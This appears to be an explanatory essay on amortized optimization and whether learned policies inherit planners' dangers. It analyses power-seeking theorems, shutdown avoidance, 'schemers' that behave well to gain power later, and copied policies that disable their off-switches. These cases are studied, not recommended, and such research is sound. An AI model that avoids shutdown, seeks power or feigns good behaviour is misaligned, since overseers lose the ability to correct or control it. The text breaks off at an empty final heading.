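# Whether amortized policies inherit the dangers of the optimizers they approximate

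## What amortized optimization is and how it differs from search

Amortized optimization is a group of machine-learning methods for optimization problems that recur many times in slightly different forms. Instead of solving each problem from scratch, engineers train a model, usually a neural network, to predict the solution from a description of the problem. The methods are called "amortized" because they spread the computation used in training across all the problems the model later solves. Training takes a lot of computation, but it happens once, and each prediction afterwards takes little. The methods are standard in statistics and in robot control, where a robot may need a new motor command many times a second and has no time to search for it.

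An amortized policy is a model of this sort for choosing actions. Given a situation, it returns in a single evaluation roughly the action that an optimizer would have found by comparing alternatives. Writers on AI risk have mostly worried about optimizers. They fear that a machine that compares actions by some objective will pick extreme ones, gather power because power serves nearly any objective, or use its abilities to pursue goals nobody wanted. But most machine learning today consists of evaluating learned maps, so it matters a good deal whether a map trained to give an optimizer's answers has the optimizer's dangers too. One could argue either way from this description alone, because the map gives nearly the same answers as the optimizer but computes them quite differently.

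### The problem and the definition

To optimize is to find the input that makes some number as small as possible: fuel burned, say, or prediction error. (Where the aim is to make something large, one puts a minus sign in front of it.) Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, starts from a whole family of such problems, written

y∗(x) ∈ argmin_y f(y; x)

The context x is whatever changes from one problem to the next. The objective f scores each candidate answer y in that context, and argmin picks the y with the lowest score. The ∈ allows for ties. For a robot, x might be the angles and speeds of its joints, y the torques to apply, and f the penalty for applying them. An ordinary solver takes one x and searches by trying a y, computing the score or its slope, moving to a better y, and repeating.

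Amos defines an amortized optimization method as having six components. Three describe the problem: the objective f, the domain of possible answers, and the space of contexts. The fourth is the context distribution p(x), which gives the probability of each context appearing in training. The last two are a model ŷ_θ(x) with parameters θ, which returns an answer for each context, and a loss, which training reduces by adjusting θ.

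A solver has no counterpart to the context distribution p(x), because it works on whatever x it receives. A learned map is trained on contexts drawn from p(x), and the definition includes no guarantee that it will work on others. Amos observes that the method does best when p(x) is narrow, and that it tends to fail when the contexts are too varied or the solution changes abruptly with x. When the method works, it is much faster than a solver. In one of his examples, using images of handwritten digits, a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while a solver starting from scratch took about 8 seconds to reach answers of the same quality.

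### Building the map and training it

A fully amortized model makes no use of f once training is over. Everything it will ever do about the objective is already in θ. A semi-amortized model, by contrast, evaluates f while it is in use, typically several times for each problem. In a common version the model learns a starting answer y₀ and then takes K steps downhill,

y_t = y_{t−1} − α ∇f(y_{t−1}; x)

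where ∇f is the slope of the objective and α the size of the step. The training runs through all K steps, so it selects a starting answer for where the steps lead and not for how good it is in itself. This is what separates semi-amortization from a warm start, in which engineers train a network to guess the solution and then give the guess to a separate solver that played no part in the training.

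The loss can take two forms. Regression compares the model's answers with known solutions and minimizes the average, over contexts drawn from p(x), of

‖y∗(x) − ŷ_θ(x)‖²

Someone has to solve a set of problems first to supply the y∗(x). The loss also doesn't depend on f, so two answers at the same distance from the solution count as equally good even if one is nearly harmless and the other disastrous. When a problem has two equally good solutions and the training data contain both, squared error pulls the map towards their average, which may be a bad answer. For example, if a drone can pass a tree equally well on the left or the right, the average of the two paths runs into the tree.

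An objective-based loss minimizes the average of f(ŷ_θ(x); x) directly, without using known solutions. Training uses the slope of f at the model's answer to adjust θ so that the answer improves. Amos points out that if there is only one context and the model simply returns θ, training with this loss is exactly gradient descent on the original problem. With many contexts, training is still gradient descent on the objective, but each step changes parameters that all the problems share. The objective therefore does guide a search, but that search is over the parameters, takes place during training, and has finished by the time anyone uses the map.

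The choice of loss seems to deserve more attention than it usually gets in discussions of whether amortized policies inherit the optimizer's dangers. A map trained by regression learns only from the optimizer's solutions, whereas with an objective-based loss, the objective f and any flaws in it shape every parameter.

### The amortization gap

This shortcut leaves an amortization gap, the amount by which the map's answer scores worse than the optimizer's, f(ŷ_θ(x); x) − f(y∗(x); x). *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on recurrent computation in vision, likens the gap to how much worse off-the-rack clothes fit than tailored ones.

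To see how the gap behaves, take f(y; x) = (y − x²)². The best answer is y = x², which scores zero, but suppose the engineer doesn't know this and can only evaluate f. The contexts x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line, a + bx. Because f happens to be the squared distance from the best answer, both losses lead to the same line, x − 1/6. Its average gap over the training range is 1/180, or about 0.006.

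| Context x | Best answer | Line's answer | Gap | Gap after ten downhill steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.007 | below 0.0000001 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.633 | 0.00004 | below 0.0000001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.028 | below 0.0000001 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.833 | 38 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.833 | 8,130 | 0.008 |

Inside the training range, the line is a decent substitute for solving the problem, but at x = 10 it is useless. The last column shows the result of using the line only as a warm start and then taking ten downhill steps with α = 1/4. Each step halves the distance to the solution, and ten steps reduce the gap about a millionfold, even at x = 10, because every step uses f at the actual context.

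How a learned map behaves outside its training range depends on the model and on the function it approximates. A quadratic model would have recovered x² exactly and been right everywhere. A very flexible model could have matched x² closely between 0 and 1 and given any values outside that range, and no amount of data from inside it would have shown which. The line undershoots here because x² curves upwards, but the error is not always on the cautious side. If the best answer were √x, the best line would be 0.8x + 0.267, which gives 8.27 at x = 10, where the right answer is 3.16.

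Amos adds that one can often check an answer by scoring it with f and pass the bad cases to a slower solver, though this safeguard requires access to f.

Researchers first measured the gap in variational autoencoders, which explain each image with a few hidden variables. For a given image, the task is to find the probability distribution q over the hidden variables that maximizes a score L[q], a lower bound on the image's log-probability. An encoder network outputs q in one pass. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) compared the encoder's q with q∗, the best distribution in the same family, which they found by optimizing separately for each image. They defined the amortization gap as L[q∗] − L[q] and distinguished it from the approximation gap, which remains because even the best distribution in the family cannot match the true one.

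With a simple Gaussian family, the amortization gap was 1.34 nats (units of natural logarithm) on handwritten digits, 4.22 on pictures of clothing and 37.47 on simplified colour photographs. The approximation gaps were 1.43, 3.06 and 14.75. Amortization therefore accounted for a larger share of the total loss on harder data. Cremer and colleagues measured these gaps on the training images, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain them. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap to 1.11 on the digits and 3.09 on the clothing.

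Accuracy drops further on new inputs. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) compares an encoder's answers on unseen digits with answers optimized for those digits, and attributes most of the model's overfitting to the encoder and only a little to the part that generates images. Part of the gap also depends on the network's design. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) analyses networks that read n observations and average them into a summary. In a one-dimensional case, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, or 1/n² if the averaging also retains products of features. The size of the gap therefore depends on the problem, the network and how familiar the input is, and anyone whose argument relies on the copy being good or poor has to say which of these they have in mind.

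Amortized optimization sometimes gives better solutions than solving each problem separately. Amos reports that Sercu and colleagues found this in protein modelling, where their amortized model outperformed the classical method. They had only limited data on each protein, and the shared model in effect pooled what it had learned from all of them.

### A policy as an amortized optimizer

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. The function Q(x, u) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action u in state x and follows its policy from then on. The best action in state x is the u that maximizes Q(x, u). Finding this action is Amos's problem with f = −Q, where states are the contexts and actions are the answers. A policy network π_θ(x), which maps the state to an action in one pass, is a fully amortized model of the solution.

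Many algorithms for continuous actions, including the deterministic policy gradient and its descendants, alternate between estimating Q for the current policy from experience and adjusting θ to raise the average of Q(x, π_θ(x)) over states from a store of past experience. The adjustment is objective-based amortization, and the store supplies the context distribution. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions, is regression-based amortization. Amos cautions that the person doing the cloning may not know what the expert was optimizing, and that calling the result amortized optimization assumes the expert had an objective.

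Because Q sums rewards far into the future, a policy trained on it can choose actions for their distant effects without looking ahead when it acts. But the policy is only as good as Q, which is itself an estimate learned from limited experience.

In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) applied the amortization gap to this setting. They compared the policy network's output with the best policy of the same form, such as the best Gaussian distribution over actions. In one state of a simulated hopping robot, the network's choice was far from the best one, although its score was not much lower. They found that such errors did little harm to the finished policy's performance but more to exploration, because the agent did not try the most valuable actions. They also noted that one-pass policies cannot adjust if the objective changes after training. They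 proposed a semi-amortized policy, in which the network receives the slope of the objective at its current output and revises that output several times before the agent acts.

The revised policies came closer to the optimum, but at the default setting the estimates of Q became more inflated than with a one-pass policy. Marino and colleagues explain that a more flexible optimizer is better at finding and exploiting regions where Q is uncertain and too high. They had to penalize uncertain estimates more heavily to reduce the inflation. This is some evidence that the amortization gap can protect a policy from mistakes in its objective, though the evidence comes from simulated robots and from errors in a learned Q, which are only one way for an objective to be wrong.

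### Millidge's distinction

The vocabulary entered the discussion of AI risk mainly through Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture. A direct optimizer, in his usage, does its optimizing on the spot, when it meets a new situation. His standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that builds a tree of possible moves and replies for the position at hand and selects the best move it finds. More computing time buys a larger tree. An amortized optimizer has learned a function from data on problems and solutions, and it answers a new problem by evaluating that function. (Marino and colleagues use "direct amortization" for a one-pass policy network, which in Millidge's terms is amortized and not direct at all.)

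Millidge's own formulas came from Bayesian statistics and puzzled some readers. One of them proposed a cleaner pair in the comments. With g for the whole system, a direct optimizer is

g(x) = argmin_{y ∈ A} L(y)

where A is the set of actions it can examine, a set that may grow with computing power. An amortized optimizer is

g(x) = f_φ(x)

where f_φ is now the learned map, and its parameters φ are those that minimized the average of L(y, f_φ(x)) over a dataset of pairs (x, y). In the direct case an argmin remains in the formula for what the system does in use. In the amortized case the argmin belongs to training.

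The notation has two problems. The L in the direct formula has to depend on the situation x, as Amos's f does, or the optimizer would give the same answer in every situation. L also changes meaning between the formulas, from a score for an action in the direct one to a mismatch with a recorded answer in the amortized one. As written, the amortized formula covers only regression, but Millidge also counts reinforcement learning without a planner as amortized, where the training data contain rewards but no correct answers. Amos's objective-based loss covers this case.

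Another commenter gave an example where the objective stays the same and only the kind of optimization changes. Suppose engineers have a reward model, a network that scores a language model's outputs. They can optimize directly by having the language model generate many outputs for each request and keeping the one with the highest score. Or they can amortize the optimization by using the scores to train the language model, which will then tend to produce a high-scoring output on the first attempt.

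Millidge also compares the two kinds of optimizer as computing power grows without limit. The direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem. The amortized one reaches the best statistical estimate of what solutions look like, given its data, and he thinks this makes it the safer of the two. A commenter replied that the data need not stay fixed, because an agent with more computing power can gather more experience, and if that experience includes the solutions people fear, the map will learn them. The objection seems right under Amos's definition, in which the engineer chooses the context distribution and the source of the solutions, and Millidge's limit describes one such choice.

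The formula g(x) = f_φ(x) means that a fixed function produces the answer, but it doesn't specify the steps inside that function. Training could in principle produce a network that itself generates candidates and compares them. Millidge grants this in a postscript. He doubts that networks of fixed depth have room for much search, though several of his commenters were less sure.

### Systems that do both

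*Going in circles is the way forward* treats amortized and iterative computation as the ends of a continuum, and many practical systems lie between them. The best-known is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. One network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who is winning. A tree search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to examine and the estimates to judge positions without playing them out to the end. Millidge describes the same arrangement in AlphaGo and EfficientZero, and regards both as direct optimizers at the core that use amortization heavily. That classification also seems fair for AlphaZero as people normally run it, since it chooses a move by comparing candidates. With the search switched off, the network can still choose moves and is then an amortized policy, so the same parameters can belong to either kind of system, depending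 on the program around them. Others have since trained amortized policies of this kind for chess.

*Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) describes a network that predicts trajectories for Astrobee, a free-flying, cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide. For every flight, Astrobee's planner solves a hard optimization problem to find a trajectory that reaches the goal with little thrust, stays within limits on speed and force, and avoids collisions. The researchers used the planner to solve about 13,000 simulated problems, then trained the network by regression to predict the resulting trajectories from the start, the goal and the position of an obstacle. On the station, the network supplied a first guess and the planner began optimizing from it. By Amos's criterion this is a warm start and not a semi-amortized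 model, because the training did not account for what the planner would do with the guess.

In February 2025 the team flew 18 trajectories, running each one with and without the network's guess. The guess cut the average number of solver iterations from 634 to 254 for flights with rotation, and from 4,182 to 2,106 for obstacles like those in training. It didn't help with unfamiliar obstacles, where the solver averaged 3,065 iterations with the guess and 2,855 without it. In most of those flights the network's trajectory was infeasible, for example because it passed through the obstacle, and the planner had to repair it. The repair only took some extra computing time, but if the network had been flying the robot by itself, the same error could have caused a collision.

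Banerjee and colleagues say that the final trajectories were equally good with either start. Their average costs support this less clearly than the text suggests, at 0.39 against 0.57 for familiar obstacles and 0.65 against 0.58 for unfamiliar ones. The sample is small, but we would expect such differences if the guess sometimes determined which of several locally best routes the planner chose. If so, even when a planner produces the final trajectory and enforces the constraints, the learned guess can still determine which permitted route it chooses.

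A language model produces each word by evaluating a learned map. When it writes out its reasoning, however, its earlier words become part of the input, and it can list several options and compare them before it answers. Millidge regards this as a very basic form of direct optimization, which makes a reasoning model a hybrid of direct and amortized optimization even though all its components are amortized.

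## Which dangers optimizers are said to have

Optimizers are said to make extreme choices, seek power and pursue whatever goal someone supplies. These dangers are separate, and an amortized policy might inherit one without the others.

Extreme choices come from errors in the objective. Suppose a delivery firm plans its routes with a program that minimizes driving time, and its map wrongly lists a footpath as a road. A driver who follows habit will probably never use the footpath, but the program compares all the routes, so it will send a van down the footpath whenever that saves a minute. The more options an optimizer compares, the more likely it is to find one whose score is far too high and choose it because of the error. Marino and colleagues saw a mild version of this when their stronger policy optimizer inflated its value estimates. Picking the best of many outputs with a flawed reward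 model carries the same risk.

Power-seeking doesn't require an error of this kind. An agent seeks power when it acts to keep more options or resources available because these would serve many goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, and turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware. The machine is right about what counts as a proof, and more computers would help it find one. Nick Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on.

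Finally, a direct optimizer pursues whatever goal it receives, because the objective is one of its inputs. If someone reverses the sign of the score in a chess program that searches for winning moves, the program will search just as capably for losing ones, without retraining. This makes planners useful for many tasks, but it also means that someone who steals a planner can use it for their own goals.

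The route planner makes an extreme choice without gaining any power, and a machine with a carefully checked goal might still gather resources to pursue that goal. Most of the mathematics concerns power-seeking, and its results depend heavily on what a system does when its goal changes.

### A tree with four endings

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Every state has a reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count, and an optimal policy collects the largest discounted total. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions in a given environment.

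An agent in a small decision tree first goes left or right. Left leads to state A, where it stays for good. Right leads to a junction, where it chooses B, C or D and then stays in that state. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward (γ = 1), the reward at the junction doesn't matter. If the rewards of the four final states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going left is optimal for a quarter of the goals and going right for three quarters. With k final states on the right instead of three, going right is optimal for k/(k + 1) of the goals.

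A less patient agent has a weaker tendency. Let all the rewards, including the junction's, be uniform between 0 and 1. Per step, left is worth r_A and right is worth

(1 − γ) r_J + γ max(r_B, r_C, r_D)

A uniform draw r_A falls below any given number between 0 and 1 with probability equal to that number, so the probability that right is better is the average of this expression. The junction's average reward is 1/2 and the average of the highest of three draws is 3/4, so the probability is 1/2 + γ/4. Right is therefore optimal for 72.5 per cent of goals at γ = 0.9 and for half of them at γ = 0, when only the next step matters.

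Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over a distribution of goals, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R is the highest total reward achievable under reward function R. The formula subtracts the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front converts the total to a per-step figure. In the tree, A has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 3/4, so going right counts as power-seeking in the formal sense and is also optimal for most goals.

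The theorems hold without the random draw. A reward function's orbit is the set of all the ways to reassign its rewards to the states. An action "tends to" be optimal if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the alternative. Four different rewards can be arranged on the four endings in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on A in 6 of them, so the other 18 favour going right. The theorem guarantees only that at least half will, but it applies to many much larger environments, provided that one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of the other.

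Shutdown fits this pattern if one treats it as a state the agent can never leave. An agent maximizing average reward tends to end up in some other state, so it tends to avoid shutdown. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man when arbitrary reward functions replace the usual score. It implies that most of these functions make it optimal to avoid an immediate collision with a ghost, because a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

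However, the action that gains more power isn't always the better one. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with access to three endings, and another leads to a state with access to only two of them. The first action gains more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is a longer route to the two shared endings, so it is optimal for only a third of goals.

The theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and a policy that is actually optimal. Counting arrangements treats each of them as equally likely, but designers choose rewards on purpose. If engineers want the agent to end in A, they put the reward there, and the other 18 arrangements don't matter. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but suspect that reward functions without bad incentives may be hard to write down. They also say they have no formal account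 of when an agent gains power at the expense of others, which is the part of Minsky's example that people find alarming.

### Dropping optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the result requires much less than optimality, which matters because real agents are seldom optimal. The paper considers any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and returns a probability for each outcome. The procedure is retargetable if changing θ can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. More exactly, it is n-fold retargetable from a small set to a large one if every θ that makes it choose from the small set has n rearrangements that make it choose from the large set, and all these rearrangements are distinct, even across different θ.

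The tree allows three such rearrangements:

| Reward function | A | B | C | D | Branch chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | left |
| A and B swapped | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | right |
| A and C swapped | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | right |
| A and D swapped | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | right |

Every reward function that sends the agent left has three partners of its own that send it right. So in any orbit, at least three quarters of the reward functions send the agent right, as before. The proof doesn't depend on the agent maximizing anything. An agent that always picks the ending with the lowest reward also goes right for three quarters of reward functions, because the same swaps redirect it.

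Turner and Tadepalli even include a procedure that ignores θ and picks an ending at random. It goes right with probability 3/4 whatever the reward function. Including it makes the theorem very general, but it also means that "power-seeking" here need not involve seeking anything, since the random procedure has no goal. Their example of a procedure that is not retargetable is a "stubborn" one that always makes the same choice.

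Power-seeking also depends on what the parameter controls. A procedure that flips a coin between left and right goes right half the time, no matter how many endings lie to the right. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to turning a steering wheel at random, as opposed to driving to a random destination. They also give an example from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose four of the five possible first moves would kill the player. If the parameter only ranks first moves, most settings lead to death, but if it ranks the situations the player might end up in later, most settings lead to survival, because far more situations are available to a living player. Power-seeking therefore follows from retargetability over distant outcomes, and a system that can be redirected only from move to move need not seek power.

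### Goals that fit the training

Developers train agents towards behaviour they approve of, rather than drawing goals at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether agents trained this way still tend to seek power. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's actions were optimal in every state it visited during training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which researchers trained an agent with a coin always at the end of the level. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

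Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it cannot return from there to any state it saw in training, so training does not constrain the rewards of the states ahead, and swapping those rewards produces another goal in the compatible set. The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but some of the other states are recurrent, which means that it can return to them and collect their reward repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, for example, a state that the agent reaches at the tenth step and never leaves is worth about 3.9 times its reward.

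Suppose shutdown is optimal under some compatible goal. Its reward must then be higher than that of any recurrent state whose discounted visits add up to more than one. Swapping the two rewards lets the agent collect the higher one repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer optimal. With n such states, n different swaps each give a different compatible goal, so avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. This lower bound is again three quarters for three recurrent states, and it is 99 per cent for 99.

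Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. One is that rewards are not negative. If every future state had a negative reward, repeated visits would make shutdown more attractive. Another is that the learned goal is drawn uniformly at random from the compatible set. This seems the least plausible assumption, and their own example counts against it. The CoinRun agent learned one of two simple goals, both of which apply to new levels in an obvious way, rather than an arbitrary list of rewards for places it had never seen. A uniform draw would give such simple goals no special weight.

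Training might also favour power-seeking more than a uniform draw would. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues for this by describing a policy that has a broad goal of its own, predicts when supervisors would penalize it, and behaves well to avoid the penalty. Such a policy would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the goal behind its good behaviour. But this argument applies only to a policy that already predicts and plans.

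Krakovna and Kramar's first assumption, that the agent learns a goal, is similar. In their model, the agent acts optimally for its learned goal even in states unlike anything in training. This assumption is natural for a planner that stores an objective and searches with it. For an amortized policy, it is close to assuming the conclusion, because a learned map can reproduce optimal actions on the training distribution without maximizing anything outside it.

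### Where the goal parameter is after amortization

The simplest learner that Turner and Tadepalli analyse is a program that tries each action many times, estimates the rewards and outputs the action that looks best. The output is one fixed action, which stays the same even if someone later changes the rewards. The program, however, is highly retargetable, since different rewards would have led it to output a different action.

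Amortized policies fit the same description. Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the trained policy. The training process turns θ into a policy, which produces a course of events, and the theorem compares the courses of events for different θ. θ enters through the objective that training minimizes if the loss is objective-based, or through the planner that supplied the solutions if the policy is trained by regression.

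Suppose engineers give a planner the four-ending tree under four goals in turn, each rewarding a different ending, and train a separate policy on its answers each time. If the copies are accurate, three of the four policies go right, but none of the four can change direction afterwards. The planner's tendency to keep options open has carried over to the set of policies, whereas its readiness to take on a new goal has not, and now belongs to whoever controls the training. (Some policies take a description of the goal as part of their input, and for them this conclusion doesn't hold as it stands.)

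θ makes a difference only if the training is good enough. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward can make it produce a policy that leaves. They then imagine a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where the first room has only a key and one of the others has a sword. If its policy stays in the first room, the key must have been worth more than the sword. If the two values were swapped, the algorithm would train a policy that leaves. They speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and in 2022 they attributed the harmlessness of existing agents to a lack of ability, not a lack of incentive. By this reasoning, the theorem becomes more relevant as amortization improves, because a wide amortization gap can prevent a policy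 from reaching the outcomes a planner would have chosen.

It is less clear what this implies about any one policy. In an online exchange about the theorems, Elstner points out that θ belongs to the training procedure, not the agent. Elstner accepts a critic's conclusion that Turner's results show only what happens when one selects from an ensemble of agents, and regards Krakovna and Kramar's work as more direct support for a claim about individual agents. Before training, someone who knows nothing about θ has some reason to expect a policy that keeps its options open. The distinction matters most after training, when one can test the policy, because its behavior in a given state is much better evidence of what it does there than a count of policies that were never trained.

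A fixed policy can seek power without doing any search. Whether an action seeks power depends on which states it leads to, and a table of stored actions can lead to the same states as a planner.

### Turner's reservations and the replies

Philosophers have questioned how much the theorems can predict. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that they don't establish instrumental convergence strongly enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Gallow's related objection that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices and don't guarantee them. The paper argues that its own case for such incentives doesn't depend on a distribution over goals, but concedes that an incentive of unknown size is not a prediction. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends power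 as a convergent goal, but notes that the principle predicts little in the many situations where no option clearly gives more power than the others. It should predict more when an agent has a chance at near-absolute power.

Turner's own doubts are about what training does. According to a footnote in the 2022 paper, reward changes a network's parameters but doesn't ensure that the network will aim at reward in unfamiliar situations. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) is much more critical of arguments that count possibilities. The main target is the argument that training will probably produce "schemers" (models that behave well in order to gain power later) because more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. Turner compares this with a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost all functions that fit the examples give wrong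 answers elsewhere, yet trained networks do learn to add, so counting the functions doesn't show which one training will find. Turner includes both power-seeking papers among the irrelevant counting arguments.

This objection seriously weakens Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw, which counts the goals that fit the training data and treats the count as a probability. It does less to weaken Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which counts reward functions that designers might supply. The theorem assumes that the training procedure is retargetable, and that procedure already includes any bias towards some functions over others. The theorem leaves open whether real training processes are retargetable towards outcomes that require power, and whether the rewards designers actually choose resemble the ones it counts.

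Turner has also conceded that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, in reply to a critic who argued that a network starting from random parameters and trained on a random reward would probably get stuck before it learned to pursue anything. Turner now thinks the theorems are informative about goals an agent holds internally and uses to plan. On this reading, the theorems apply directly to planners, but to an amortized policy only if it has learned to plan.

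One reply in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* is that the people associated with counting arguments always meant to count settings of a network's parameters, not functions. Many settings can implement the same function. The evidence is mixed, since a commenter quotes Evan Hubinger, a proponent, as saying that he sometimes means one and sometimes the other. Turner answers that nobody understands parameter space well enough to count there.

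Another commenter asks about training a capable system for a very long time on outcomes in varied environments, until it pursues specific results in all sorts of circumstances. Turner had explicitly excluded such training from the essay, which is about language models that learn mainly by predicting text. Turner concedes that it "could be a very bad idea", because training for agency may well produce agency, but doesn't think disaster would be the default.

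A commenter who is evidently Millidge applies his distinction between amortized and direct optimization here. He agrees that amortized reinforcement learning only produces heuristics that happen to earn reward, but he expects future systems to combine them with tree search, which does maximize reward, and he thinks most of the danger lies in that direct optimization. Turner replies that direct optimization has not worked at scale, and that AlphaZero was still extremely good without its tree search. Another commenter objects that a large enough search corrects the network's errors and converges on the true outcome of the game. Turner holds that most of AlphaZero's optimization comes from the learned network, so the search doesn't make reward the system's aim. Unlimited search would converge as the commenter claims, but any real program stops early and relies on the network's estimates to a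 degree that one can measure.

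## The argument that a good copy acts as dangerously as the original

The power-seeking theorems count the goals that someone might give to a training process, and they leave it unclear what any single trained policy will do. A more direct argument sets goals aside and looks only at the behaviour the policy has copied. If a planner does something dangerous while it produces the training data, a policy that has learned to act like the planner will do it too. Set out in steps, the argument is:

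1. In some training situations, the planner takes dangerous actions.
2. In those situations, the policy takes nearly the same actions as the planner.
3. The harm an action does depends on the action and the situation, not on the computation that selected it.
4. So in those situations, the policy is nearly as harmful as the planner.

The conclusion applies only to situations like those in training, but in those situations it is hard to avoid if the premises are true.

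The premise about computation seems right for any single action. A van on a footpath does the same damage whether a program has just compared all the routes or a network has memorized the answer. The argument doesn't cover new situations, so it isn't refuted by the planner's ability to respond to countermeasures. If engineers move the off-switch, for example, the planner will search again and perhaps find it, while the copy might keep reaching for the old place. The copy could even be more dangerous than the planner, because a policy that chooses actions in a fraction of the time can act more often and on cheaper hardware.

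It is less obvious that the planner takes dangerous actions in training. Engineers who saw a planner disable its off-switch would presumably fix it before copying it, and a planner in a simulator has few chances to gain power over anything real. The argument therefore matters most when nobody recognizes that an action is dangerous, or when there is too much training data to check.

The mathematics can show how closely a network must match its planner for the argument to hold. Whether real networks match their planners that closely is an empirical question, which researchers have studied in chess.

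### From single actions to whole episodes

Suppose the planner and the copy each act for T steps. Each produces a probability distribution over episodes, which are sequences of states and actions. The total variation distance δ between these distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. So if the planner disables its off-switch with probability p, the copy does so with a probability between p − δ and p + δ.

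Engineers usually measure errors on single actions, not on episodes. Let ε be the probability that the copy would choose a different action from the planner, averaged over the states the planner itself visits. Then

δ ≤ Tε

To see why, imagine running the planner for one episode and checking at every step what the copy would have done. As long as the two agree, the copy would have produced exactly the same episode, given the same luck in the environment. The probability of a disagreement somewhere in the episode is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is Tε. Only those episodes can differ, so no event can change its probability by more than Tε. (If the planner itself chooses at random, ε has to be the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities. Two independent draws from the same random policy will often differ, although the policies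 are identical.)

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves a similar result for rewards. If the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and R, the copy's average reward falls short of the original's by at most R times the probability that the two disagree at least once during the episode. If the total reward is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the copy's probability of causing the event falls short of the original's by at most the probability of such a disagreement.

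For example, suppose a copy's choice differs from its planner's on one action in a thousand (ε = 0.001), episodes last 50 steps (T = 50), and the planner disables its off-switch in 30 per cent of them. Then Tε is 0.05, so the copy disables the switch in 25 to 35 per cent of episodes. We can conclude this without knowing how the network works or whether it has anything like a goal.

The lower figure corresponds to the worst case for the argument, in which every one of the copy's errors falls on the action that matters. If the planner disables the switch once in each of those episodes, this action makes up 0.3/50, or 0.6 per cent, of all its steps. The copy disagrees on 0.1 per cent of steps, so it can miss at most a sixth of these actions. More generally, if dangerous actions make up a fraction f of the planner's steps, the copy would repeat at least

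1 − ε/f

of them when placed in the same states. The argument is strong when the dangerous behaviour is much more common than the copy's errors.

### When the dangerous situation is rare

Many of the situations people worry about are rare. Suppose the chance to seize power arises in one of every 10,000 states, and the planner takes it every time. Then f is 0.0001, a tenth of ε, and the formula gives a negative number. A copy that never seized power would differ from the planner on only 0.01 per cent of steps, well within its error rate of 0.1 per cent.

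The bound on episodes is no more useful. With 50 steps, the planner seizes power in at most 0.5 per cent of episodes, so we can conclude only that the copy does so in between none and 5.5 per cent of them, the upper figure being eleven times the planner's maximum. To guarantee that the copy seizes power in at least half of the states where the planner does, engineers would have to show that ε is no more than 1 in 20,000. Ordinary testing wouldn't help much either, because a random sample of 10,000 states has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none of these states.

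The copy may still be dangerous even though this argument fails. A network might well learn from common situations that the planner keeps its options open, and do the same in rare ones. But that depends on how the network generalizes, which the error rate alone can't establish.

### Compounding errors

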